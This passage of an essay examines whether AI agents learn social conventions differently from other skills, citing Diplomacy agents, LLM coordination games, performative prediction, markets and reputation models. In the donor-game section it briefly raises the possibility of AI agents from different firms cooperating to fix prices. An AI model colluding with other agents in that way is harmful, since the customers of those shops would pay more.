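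A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%. The team put one agent of one type in a game with six of another. DipNet learned by imitating human games, and SearchBot adds a one-step search to networks trained on human games. The "human-start" agent in the table also began with such networks and then improved by self-play.

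| Lone agent | Among six DORAs | Among six SearchBots | Among six DipNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | – | 11.0% | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | 1.1% | – | 49.4% |
| DipNet | 0.0% | 0.8% | – |
| Human-start | 3.2% | 36.3% | 45.6% |

Any agent trained on human data does terribly against six copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that a single DORA playing against agents trained on human data does no better than average. That is true when the other agents are SearchBots. Against DipNets, which are much weaker, DORA does better than average, but SearchBot does more than twice as well as DORA.

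The team's most informative test suggests that separate training runs of DORA develop different ways of cooperating. They trained DORA a second time, changing only the random seed, and put one agent from each run among six from the other. If DORA were simply a poor seven-player agent, the lone agents should have scored about 14.3%, since all seven players would have been equally weak. They scored 7.5% and 3.2%. Apparently the two runs did not share a way of cooperating, much as in the lever game, so the success of six DORAs against a different seventh player is probably not just a matter of weak agents crowding out the seventh.

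### Staying close to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that in games involving cooperation, even infinite computing power would not make self-play alone reliable with people. Their repair is to reward the agent for winning and penalise it for departing from human play. They first train a model to imitate human games. Its probabilities for each action form the anchor τ. The agent then chooses its own probabilities π to maximise

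$$\tilde{u}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where *u* is the expected score, given what the others do, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ determines how much the departure costs. With λ at zero the agent considers only the score, and with a very large λ it just imitates people.

When the planning calculation has run long enough, the probability of an action is roughly proportional to τ·exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose action A nine times out of ten and B otherwise, but B's expected score is 0.1 higher. With λ = 0.1, the agent plays B about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it nearly always plays B. If people never play an action, the agent never plays it either, however much it would raise the score.

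The finished agent, Diplodocus, plans as though λ varies among the other players, with some staying close to the imitation model and others more concerned with winning. It plays with a low λ itself, so it can expect human conventions from the others without copying their mistakes.

The team entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The ranking below covers the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. The ± figures are one standard error.

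| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus outplays the best humans. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

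The team trained BRBot, the most revealing comparison, to do as well as possible against a fixed imitation of human players, and it still scored ten points more than DORA. Diplodocus's further gain over BRBot was within the margin of error in this tournament, though it was clearer in games among AI agents. So much of the improvement in games with people seems to come from knowing how people play.

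Starting from human data is not enough to preserve human conventions. The team also tracked how well agents predicted the moves in about 630 human games held out of the imitation model's training. Without the penalty, an agent that started from human play drifted away from it as self-play went on. Language models also start from human data before reinforcement learning, so they could in principle lose conventions in the same way.

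Diplodocus plays without exchanging messages. Meta's Cicero (2022) added a language model to this kind of planning so that it could negotiate with people in English. Language is the clearest case of a convention that self-play can't recover. Agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English, so Cicero had to learn it from people.

### Language models among their copies

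Language models have absorbed far more human convention than any Diplomacy agent, but a model won't necessarily follow a convention that is in its training data. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players prefer different options but both do better if they choose the same one. People who play it repeatedly often take turns getting their preferred option. GPT-4's partner was a simple program that alternated in this way, but GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred.

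When the experimenters asked GPT-4 for a prediction, it nevertheless predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 if it was only watching the game. When they had it predict before each choice, it started taking turns in round 6. Lack of data can't explain its failure to take turns without this prompt, since the information was there. The failure also doesn't look like a difference in kind, since a change to the prompt fixed it. The published version, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), adds human players and also reports better coordination with this sort of prompting.

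Later models varied widely on the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated rounds, GPT-4o coordinated moderately, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These results are for each model separately, so they don't show how well Claude would coordinate with Llama.

Groups of models can also create conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a "naming game" among 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the group settled on one letter within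 about 15 rounds, and with the fourth it took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

The winning letter depended partly on a bias that emerged as the agents interacted. With only two letters to choose from, they showed no preference at first but had one by their third interaction. In one case, an agent chose M 85% of the time after two failed attempts to match, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped. This tilted the whole group towards M. Tests on a single agent before the game would not have revealed the bias, which is a good reason not to infer how a group will behave from its members' individual scores.

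In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubted that anything had emerged. The scientific literature on such games is probably in the training data, so the models could be reproducing it. When they gave 14 models the game's rules, most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it. They also objected that the experiment's code reduces an agent's vocabulary to the last word that matched, which makes repetition trivial.

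In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the vocabulary rule as a standard part of the naming game. Their better argument is that the recognised strategy would not produce the result. When asked, every model they tested described the game as having a single partner. If each pair stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. A small committed minority that always used another letter could also overturn an established convention, whereas agents repeating a known solution should have kept to the winning letter.

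Both sides may be right about different things. The models may well have learned from books how coordination games work, but they can't have read which letter this group would choose, because nobody had chosen it yet. Human data can supply a general skill at coordinating and existing conventions, but a new convention has to come from the group's interaction.

However, all the agents in a group were copies of one model, so the experiment was rather like self-play. When the list contained the whole alphabet, the groups always agreed on A, because nearly every agent started with it. The favoured letters also varied between models, so two groups built on different models could end up as incompatible as two runs of DORA.

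### Unfamiliar partners

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, tested language-model agents with partners they had not met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries from 25 teams. Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed by writing the code around it, such as its memory and instructions.

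The agents played five types of text-based scenario: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and a reality show made up of small games. In "resident" scenarios, most of the players were copies of the entrant's agent. In "visitor" scenarios, the entrant's agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others, much like the lone DORA. The final scenarios and some of the characters were new to the entrants.

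The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each type of scenario with the abilities it seemed to require. Each of the following requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

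The result for conventions is weak because only the reality show carried that label, so difficulty with conventions can't be separated from difficulty with something else about the show. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues accept that this gap may reflect overfitting to those scenarios and not a ceiling on what language models can do. They tested one small model, which sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer, so the low average is weak evidence about the far larger models of 2026. The visitor design is more valuable than the score, and repeating it with current models would be a much better test.

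### How far human data can close the gap

The failure of self-play doesn't neatly separate social tasks from solitary ones. Poker players watch, judge and adapt to one another, and agents based on self-play have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright identify two conditions under which self-play should succeed in this way. The game must be close to a sum of separate two-player games, each with a constant total payoff, and any equilibrium of the whole game must be close to an equilibrium within each pair. The example with the two attackers meets the first condition but not the second, because each attacker would gain from attacking player 0 if that were the only game he was playing. MacQueen and Wright's experiments on a simplified form of poker suggest that self-play ends up in a region of the game where both conditions roughly hold. Self-play fails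 completely when two strangers face ten levers, even though they barely interact.

The rules of Go contain everything an agent needs, but the rules of Diplomacy leave out how the other players expect to cooperate. This is a difference in kind for a system that learns only by self-play, because no amount of extra training will supply the missing information.

If established conventions appear in human data, developers can train a system on that data, so the gap seems to be a difference of degree for any system that isn't restricted to self-play. Diplodocus did well because it had human games to learn from, and language models have most of what people have written. But the data also has to describe the people the agent will meet. The tournament's organisers recruited players from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website, so those players presumably shared most of the habits in the training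 games. There is no comparable dataset on how suppliers in the shop's town like to arrange their deliveries.

An agent without such a corpus can still learn by watching. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work in which a small amount of observed behaviour was enough to steer self-play towards a group's existing convention. In the lever game, seeing a partner's choice once would raise the expected score from 0.11 to 1.0, as long as the partner stuck to that lever. The agent needs only log₂ 9, or about three bits, of information to learn that convention. The formal argument alone gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't learn many conventions this way. Doing so in a town is difficult because there are a great many of them, and most are not visible until somebody breaks one.

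## Markets and reputations: predicting people who react to the prediction

In markets, and to some extent in reputations, a pattern can change because somebody has learned it. This is the basis of a second formal argument for a difference in kind. If a share tends to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, traders who notice will buy on Friday and sell on Monday, and their trades will push the two prices together. By contrast, an agent that learns to drive on the left doesn't weaken the custom and, if anything, strengthens it.

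### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is about forecasts that influence what they forecast. In one example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The standard theory of learning from examples assumes that the cases come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model's parameters θ, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ). A model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ on the cases Z that arise once people act on its forecasts:

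$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\ \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the forecasts and the cases that test them. Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect data while the current model is in use, fit a new model to it, deploy that model and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

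Suppose a website in the shop's town publishes a forecast *f* of next week's change in the price of bread, in pence, and the actual change averages 10 + *e* × *f*. The number *e* describes how people react. If customers stock up when they expect a rise, they drive the price up further and *e* is positive. If bakers bake more when they expect a rise, the extra bread brings the price down and *e* is negative. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast is the average of the outcomes in the data, so each round of retraining gives

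$$f_{t+1} = 10 + e f_t$$

| *e* | Successive forecasts, starting from 0 | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | 20 |
| −1.5 | 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 … | 4 |

The stable forecast is 10/(1 − *e*). Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from this value by *e*, so the forecasts converge on it when *e* is between −1 and 1. When *e* is −1.5, a forecast of 4 would be correct, since 10 − 6 = 4, but retraining produces forecasts that alternate above and below 4 and move further from it each round.

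Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε be the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and β the fastest rate at which its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$$

For squared error, γ and β are equal, so people's reaction has to be weaker than one for one, as in the bread example. At or above that limit, retraining can fail to converge. If people react abruptly, there may be no stable point. For example, if the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

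Some learners can cope with a strong reaction. The bread forecast diverges because each round of retraining uses only the latest data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. If the website pools its last two rounds, its forecasts run 0, 10, 2.5, 0.6, 7.7, 3.8 and eventually settle at 4. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes other variants, including one that trains against a range of plausible distributions because the developer doesn't know the real one.

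A learner can do better still if it knows that its own forecasts affect the outcome. The failing learner lacked only this idea. Suppose a forecast of 0 led to a change of 10, and a forecast of 10 led to a change of −5. Ignoring random noise, these two observations are enough to work out *e* and go straight to a forecast of 4.

A stable model can also be a bad one. Suppose a lender forecasts repayment from whether an applicant's house number is odd or even, which has nothing to do with their finances. Applicants with higher forecasts get cheaper loans, so they repay more often. Their chance of repayment is 50% plus 0.8 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the lender starts out certain that applicants with odd numbers will repay and those with even numbers won't, 90% of the first group repay and 10% of the second, and the average squared error is 0.1. After retraining, the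 forecasts become 90% and 10%, and the real rates become 82% and 18%. Further retraining moves every forecast toward 50%, the stable point, where the error is 0.25, the worst possible in this set-up.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies the range of ε in which this can happen. In one of its examples, methods that look for stable points converge on a maximum of the performative risk when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues show, though, that stable and optimal models lie close together when the reaction is weak. But the lender example also shows why minimising performative risk is a strange goal, since the lender's most accurate forecasts discriminated arbitrarily and caused the outcomes they predicted.

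A more serious limitation for the question of social learning is that people in this framework react but do not learn, because deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution both times. A baker whom the shop has undercut twice may react quite differently the third time. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that the framework also relies on smooth reactions and does not model what people want.

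### Patterns that traders remove

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, considers a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. A standard statistical rule gives heads a probability of 10/11 on the next toss. In finance, he says, if everyone else saw those nine tosses, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty. The coin is a joke about what physics would be like if it worked as markets do, with heads standing for an above-average return.

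The joke works because every buyer needs a seller. If everybody knows that a share will go up, nobody will sell it at today's price, so the price rises until it is as likely to fall as to rise further. Earning more than the going rate for a given risk therefore requires knowing something that other traders don't.

More complicated patterns can also break down when people trade on them. Suppose two shares have always moved in opposite directions. Fund managers will borrow money to buy both, expecting gains on one to offset losses on the other, and their buying pushes both prices up. When prices slip, some managers have to sell both shares to repay their loans, and the two fall together.

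A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post makes the claim more precise by pointing out that future events can remain predictable even when future prices do not. If everyone knows that the coin favours heads, a contract that pays a dollar for heads will cost about 91 cents. The coin is still biased, but buying the contract earns nothing on average. Another reader adds that a pattern disappears only if somebody can make money by removing it. Two shares in the same company will keep nearly the same price however many people notice.

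McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked the later performance of portfolios based on 97 variables that earlier research had linked to differences in stock returns. Returns were 26% lower outside the period the original researchers had studied, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that had earned 1% a month in the original period would earn 0.74% outside it and 0.42% after publication.

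The first drop is an upper limit on the effect of data mining, in which researchers try many variables until, by luck, one seems to work. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who had learned of the research. In Fortune (2012), McLean explained that these investors trade on the published strategy, which brings prices closer to what the companies are worth and makes the strategy less profitable. Because publication was not randomised, other changes in the market may account for some of the second drop.

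That still leaves 42% of the original return. Some of it should survive, because a trader has no reason to exploit a pattern once the profit no longer covers the cost and risk. Consistent with this, McLean and Pontiff found higher returns for portfolios concentrated in stocks that are hard to trade or have high risks of their own. An agent can also learn the market regularity they found, which is that a published pattern will probably lose more than half of its return.

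Yudkowsky doesn't extend the argument to society in general, and he lists human behaviour, along with falling apples, among the things for which ordinary inductive reasoning works. Many customs are like the bread price with a positive *e*, since people follow them partly because they expect others to. The effect also doesn't require a society. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) uses "anti-inductive" more broadly, for anything that works against attempts to understand it. Bacteria come close to this, even though they have no beliefs, because they evolve resistance to an antibiotic once doctors rely on it.

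### When honesty pays

A reputation consists of other people's beliefs, so the shop's agent can't look it up in its own records. Experimenting is also risky, because an agent that pays late to find out how much lateness a supplier will tolerate damages its reputation in the process.

It is possible to work out when honesty pays for an agent that cares only about profit. Suppose a supplier delivers before payment, and each order the agent pays for earns it a profit *g*. By not paying, it would gain an extra *t* once, and the supplier would never deliver again. Let δ be the probability that each order will be followed by another as long as the relationship lasts. An honest agent expects *g* + δ*g* + δ²*g* and so on, which adds up to *g*/(1 − δ). A cheat gets *g* + *t*. Honesty pays if

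$$\frac{g}{1-\delta} \ge g + t, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{t}{g+t}$$

With a profit of £10 per order and £40 to gain by cheating, δ has to be at least 0.8 for honesty to pay, which means the agent expects at least four more orders on average. If the supplier would also warn four others who do as much business with the shop, cheating would lose five times as many orders, and honesty would pay for any δ above about 0.44.

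The agent can find *g* and *t* in its accounts, but whether the suppliers talk to one another depends on the town. Suppliers can do the same calculation, so they may stop giving credit to a shop that puts up a closing-down sign, even if its owner is honest.

Reputation can sustain cooperation even between people who will never meet again, as long as others hear how they behaved. Economists and biologists call this indirect reciprocity and usually study it with the donor game. Players meet at random, and one can bear a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. Everyone would gain if everyone gave, but each player keeps *c* by refusing.

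Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, summarise an influential model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. A player's "image score" goes up when she gives and down when she refuses, and donors give only to players whose score is high enough. This strategy is stable against people who never give if

$$qb > c$$

where *q* is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Refusing saves *c* now and costs *b* later, but only if the next donor has heard about it. If a gift is worth twice what it costs, more than half of donors must be informed.

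In this model, players who give to everyone do just as well as those who check scores, as long as nobody is cheating. These indiscriminate givers can therefore become common, which leaves cheats plenty of people to exploit. Later models solve this problem by making a donor's reputation depend partly on whom the donor refused. If players can have only a good or a bad reputation, eight norms keep cooperation stable, and under all of them a good player who refuses to help a bad one stays good.

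Refusing to give can ruin one player's reputation and leave another's intact. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know the recipient's reputation, which depends on how the recipient treated somebody else. This makes reputation thoroughly social but not hard to represent. If there are only two possible reputations, a program can store each player's as a single bit.

### Twelve agents with ten units each

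Vallinder and Hughes tested whether groups of language-model agents would develop such norms without being told about them. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each. In every round a donor decided how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice, so an agent could not return a favour directly. Donors saw what the recipient had done in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had done in the round before that, and the same information for one more step back.

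After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and then the game began again. This went on for ten generations in all. Nobody retrained the models, so all the learning came from this advice and selection.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little improvement, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. The outcome also depended on chance. Two of the five Claude groups failed to establish cooperation. Those two gave away an average of 44% and 47% in their first generation, while the three that succeeded gave away 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that groups below some threshold of initial generosity will fail to cooperate, though five groups is a small sample for inferring a threshold.

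In one variation, donors saw only the recipient's last action. Cooperation weakened among the Claude agents and disappeared among the Gemini agents, perhaps because a refusal is hard to judge without knowing whom the player refused. In another, donors could give up some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude groups did somewhat better with this option but used it in only 0.06% of encounters, so any benefit must have come largely from the threat of its use, or from luck. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and made themselves much poorer.

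These results undermine the idea that any capable language model will develop cooperative norms, which is the modest conclusion Vallinder and Hughes drew. The results are much weaker evidence that social ability is separate from general ability. The three models differed in size and cost as well as in training, and all of them date from 2024. A group's wealth is also a poor measure of its members' skill, because refusing to give is sensible when no one else gives. A better test would put one agent of each kind into an established group, as the visitor scenarios in the Concordia contest did.

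Cooperation among agents isn't always good for everyone else, either. Vallinder and Hughes would not want agents from different firms to cooperate to fix prices. If the shop and the baker across the road used the same model, their customers might prefer the two agents to be worse at cooperating.

### Learners who are learning about each other

In the donor game, each agent's best strategy depends on what the others will do, while the others are working out what it will do. Performative prediction leaves out this mutual dependence. It isn't obvious that learners in this position can ever come to predict one another.

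Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who repeat a game indefinitely will eventually predict each other accurately and play an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays the best reply to its current beliefs. Those beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using.

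The condition matters because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. A learner can sometimes manage with hypotheses that are only close to the truth, but if none are close, more evidence may not help.

Suppose the shop's agent considers three possibilities about the baker: she never changes her prices, she copies the shop's, or she always charges a penny less. In fact she is also a learner, with her own list of possibilities about the agent, and every morning she picks the best price given that list. None of the agent's three hypotheses describes her. If the agent adds one that does, its best reply becomes more complicated and may no longer be on her list. This is the grain-of-truth problem, in which each learner's hypotheses have to include other learners who are modelling it.

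*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy on a given list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, the best reply is also on the list, so the players learn to predict each other. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer on it.

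Longer lists can't always solve this. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin as heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both learned to predict the other's next move with certainty, the first would always match and the second would always avoid matching, which is impossible. Unless somebody plays at random, at least one player will never learn to predict the other.

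The economist John Nachbar proved a much more general result in 1997. Roughly, in many repeated games, no beliefs let players learn a wide and even-handed range of strategies while keeping their own best replies within that range. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, a forum post on related problems, accordingly calls the grain-of-truth requirement "very strict". Taken alone, this seems to strongly support a difference in kind. The usual way to handle uncertainty about a fixed world is to consider a wide enough set of hypotheses, but in these games widening the set can push the players' best replies outside it.

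### An oracle that can toss a coin

Prediction is difficult here because it is circular. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that two programs that try to predict each other by simulation will never finish, because each simulation contains another. No procedure can correctly predict every program either, because someone could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

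The proposed way out is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether another program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number *p*, even if that program also queries the oracle. When the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs the number that the answer implies is less likely. If the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program outputs each number half the time, and there is no contradiction. Choosing each option half the time is also the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies.

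Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every strategy a computer could follow, as well as the best replies of Bayesian learners who consider the whole class. Each learner can therefore include the others among its hypotheses, however elaborately they reason about it. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) reported that the 2016 paper had not fully solved the problem in Kalai and Lehrer's original form, and supplied the missing proof. Leike and Taylor were co-authors on both papers.

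The guarantee for Bayesian learners requires them to know which game they are playing. If they don't, they can get stuck. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. Each could do better, but each believes that changing its routine would probably leave it with nothing from then on, so neither tries it and learns whether that is true. A newcomer to a market who is sure that haggling once would get him banned is stuck in the same way.

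The remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This produces enough experimentation for all the players to approach an equilibrium, even in an unknown game. More exactly, for any small ε, the probability that a player could gain more than ε by changing strategy goes to zero.

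No computer can run this exactly. An algorithm can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, but there's no general way to tell how close it has come. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical but hope it will lead to practical methods.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend the idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by having each agent predict its own actions as well as everybody else's. The agent can then treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability *s*, it expects 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from defecting. Cooperation is better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%, which includes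 playing against an exact copy, where *s* is 1.

Orthodox game theorists reject this reasoning, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its opponent's, and the agent does better by defecting whatever the opponent does. Meulemans and colleagues think that agents who are part of the world they are predicting should take their similarity to their opponents into account. They therefore replace the usual equilibria with "embedded equilibria", and prove that their learners converge to one version of these if the grain-of-truth condition holds. The dispute could matter in practice when many agents are instances of the same model.

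Meulemans and colleagues also criticise the way developers currently train language models, partly because, as Lehman and colleagues noted, standard reinforcement learning assumes an unchanging world. Its most impressive results with several agents have come from purely competitive or purely cooperative games, and Meulemans and colleagues consider the mixed case, which includes most of social life, unsolved. They conclude that models must train with other agents to gain social abilities beyond those in human data. That would be a different kind of training, although their ideal agent relies on prediction, an ability that pretraining already develops.

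### A harder class of problem

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't refute the claim that guarantees fail in social settings, because their framework fixes people's reactions in advance. Leike and colleagues' theorem comes much closer to refuting it, because its guarantee holds in the limit whatever computable strategy the other players follow, including one that learns.

Both theories can also be restated in familiar terms. Perdomo and colleagues say that any problem of performative prediction can be recast as reinforcement learning, but that this loses the structure that makes it tractable. For Leike and colleagues, the game and the other players together form an ordinary environment from each agent's point of view. Mathematically, then, the argument defines a harder class of problems but doesn't prove a difference in kind. In these problems, "the best answer" can mean an optimum, a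 stable point or an equilibrium, and these may be far apart.

The difference is greater for some learning methods. When *e* is −1.5, more rounds of simple retraining only make the bread forecast worse, while a learner that represents people's reactions needs just two observations to get it right. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about self-fulfilling prophecies, bubbles and reputations, so they probably have the concept that people react to predictions. But they can still fail to apply it. GPT-4 correctly predicted that its partner would take turns, yet didn't take turns itself.

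The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when reputation is at stake, because it compares an agent with the best that anyone could do from the agent's current position. An agent running a shop could lose every supplier's trust while experimenting and still count as optimal, as long as it then does as well as possible for a shop that no supplier trusts. None of these theorems limits how much trust the agent can lose before it has learned enough.

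## The view that the difference lies in learning on the job

Whoever takes over the shop will have to learn the town's customs after arriving, because nobody has written them down. A human manager would learn them on the job. Continual learning means learning during use and retaining what was learned, and several writers think its absence explains much of what current models do badly. On this view, the gap is in how models learn, and it matters little whether they are learning about people, cells or software.

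### Skills built in before the job starts

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of firms, supported by AI companies, that build training environments. In these, models practise tasks such as using a web browser or writing a financial model in Excel, and earn verifiable rewards. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might use before they start work. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as employees do, this preparation is pointless, because they could pick up Excel when they needed it, and that if they won't, AI that can do most people's jobs is not close.

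Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one, and she thought AI would struggle with this. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply overlooked why people are worth employing. A person can learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then learn the next small task, from a colleague's explanation or her own mistakes, so nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task.

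Training a skill once may still be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it at work, depending on how many copies use the skill. If a bookkeeping course for a model costs £1 million and 100,000 shops benefit, each shop's share is £10. A course on which families in one town don't speak to each other might be useful to only one shop, which would have to cover the full cost. Patel accepts the economic argument for training models to use browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

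The dilemma is less strict than it seems, because learning on the job comes in degrees, as Patel says when he predicts gradual progress. People also spend years at school before they start work, and that doesn't mean they can't learn afterwards.

Patel also infers from AI companies' revenue that models lack something important. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he estimated that the companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for models that could replace them. That estimate was soon out of date. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic alone had passed $65 billion in annualized revenue by the end of July, which is between two and three orders of magnitude below those wages. This growth doesn't refute Patel, who expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars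 by 2030 without full automation.

Some people attribute the shortfall to the time businesses take to adopt any new technology. Patel answers with an observation from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in a new economy immediately. Their situation resembles the shop example, since an immigrant also arrives without knowing the local customs. But immigrants have already lived in one society, so we can't tell from their success whether they are using a general ability to learn or a lifetime of practice with people.

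### Handing the job to a stranger

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted that reinforcement learning would make language models reliable tools for some fixed environments, but that the models would fail elsewhere. He thought real agency means keeping to a goal even after the problem has become very complicated to express in the patterns a model memorised in training.

In the discussion of that post, Byrnes suggested a way to sort long tasks into two types. In the first, an employer could fire Alice partway through and replace her with a capable stranger, who would carry on smoothly after a short talk with her and a look at her notes. Byrnes expected future models to manage these "tag-team" tasks, but to struggle, now and forever, with tasks where Alice has built up a web of connected knowledge that exists nowhere on the internet.

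The test suits language models because they start every new conversation in Bob's position. Their parameters haven't changed, and whatever they worked out last time is gone unless somebody saved it.

Alice could hand over the shop's stocktaking or tax return at any point. Dealing with the suppliers is harder to hand over. She knows that the egg man means Friday when he says "no hurry", that he took offence last spring at a joke about his van, and that the dairy farmer is his cousin and hears about everything. She could put each of these facts in a note, but she would first have to realise that it will matter, and she might not think of the cousin until a quarrel about eggs had led the dairy farmer to stop delivering milk.

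The programmer ezyang (2026) describes software projects in much the same way. A developer could write out everything a model needs to know about one project, but would have to do it again for the next. General advice on how to find things out would be easier to reuse but less useful, and the model might have to ask people for some of the information. If continual learning worked, the developer could skip this and let the model build its understanding by reading code, talking to colleagues and doing projects.

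A handover can lose the agent's knowledge or the suppliers' trust. If the company replaces the shop's agent overnight but keeps its name, the suppliers will go on giving credit, but the new agent won't know about the cousin. The copy that opened across town under a new name knew about the cousin but got no credit. The tag-team argument explains only the loss of knowledge. The loss of trust is what matters to the constitutive view, and no improvement in memory would fix it.

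### A world too big to learn in advance

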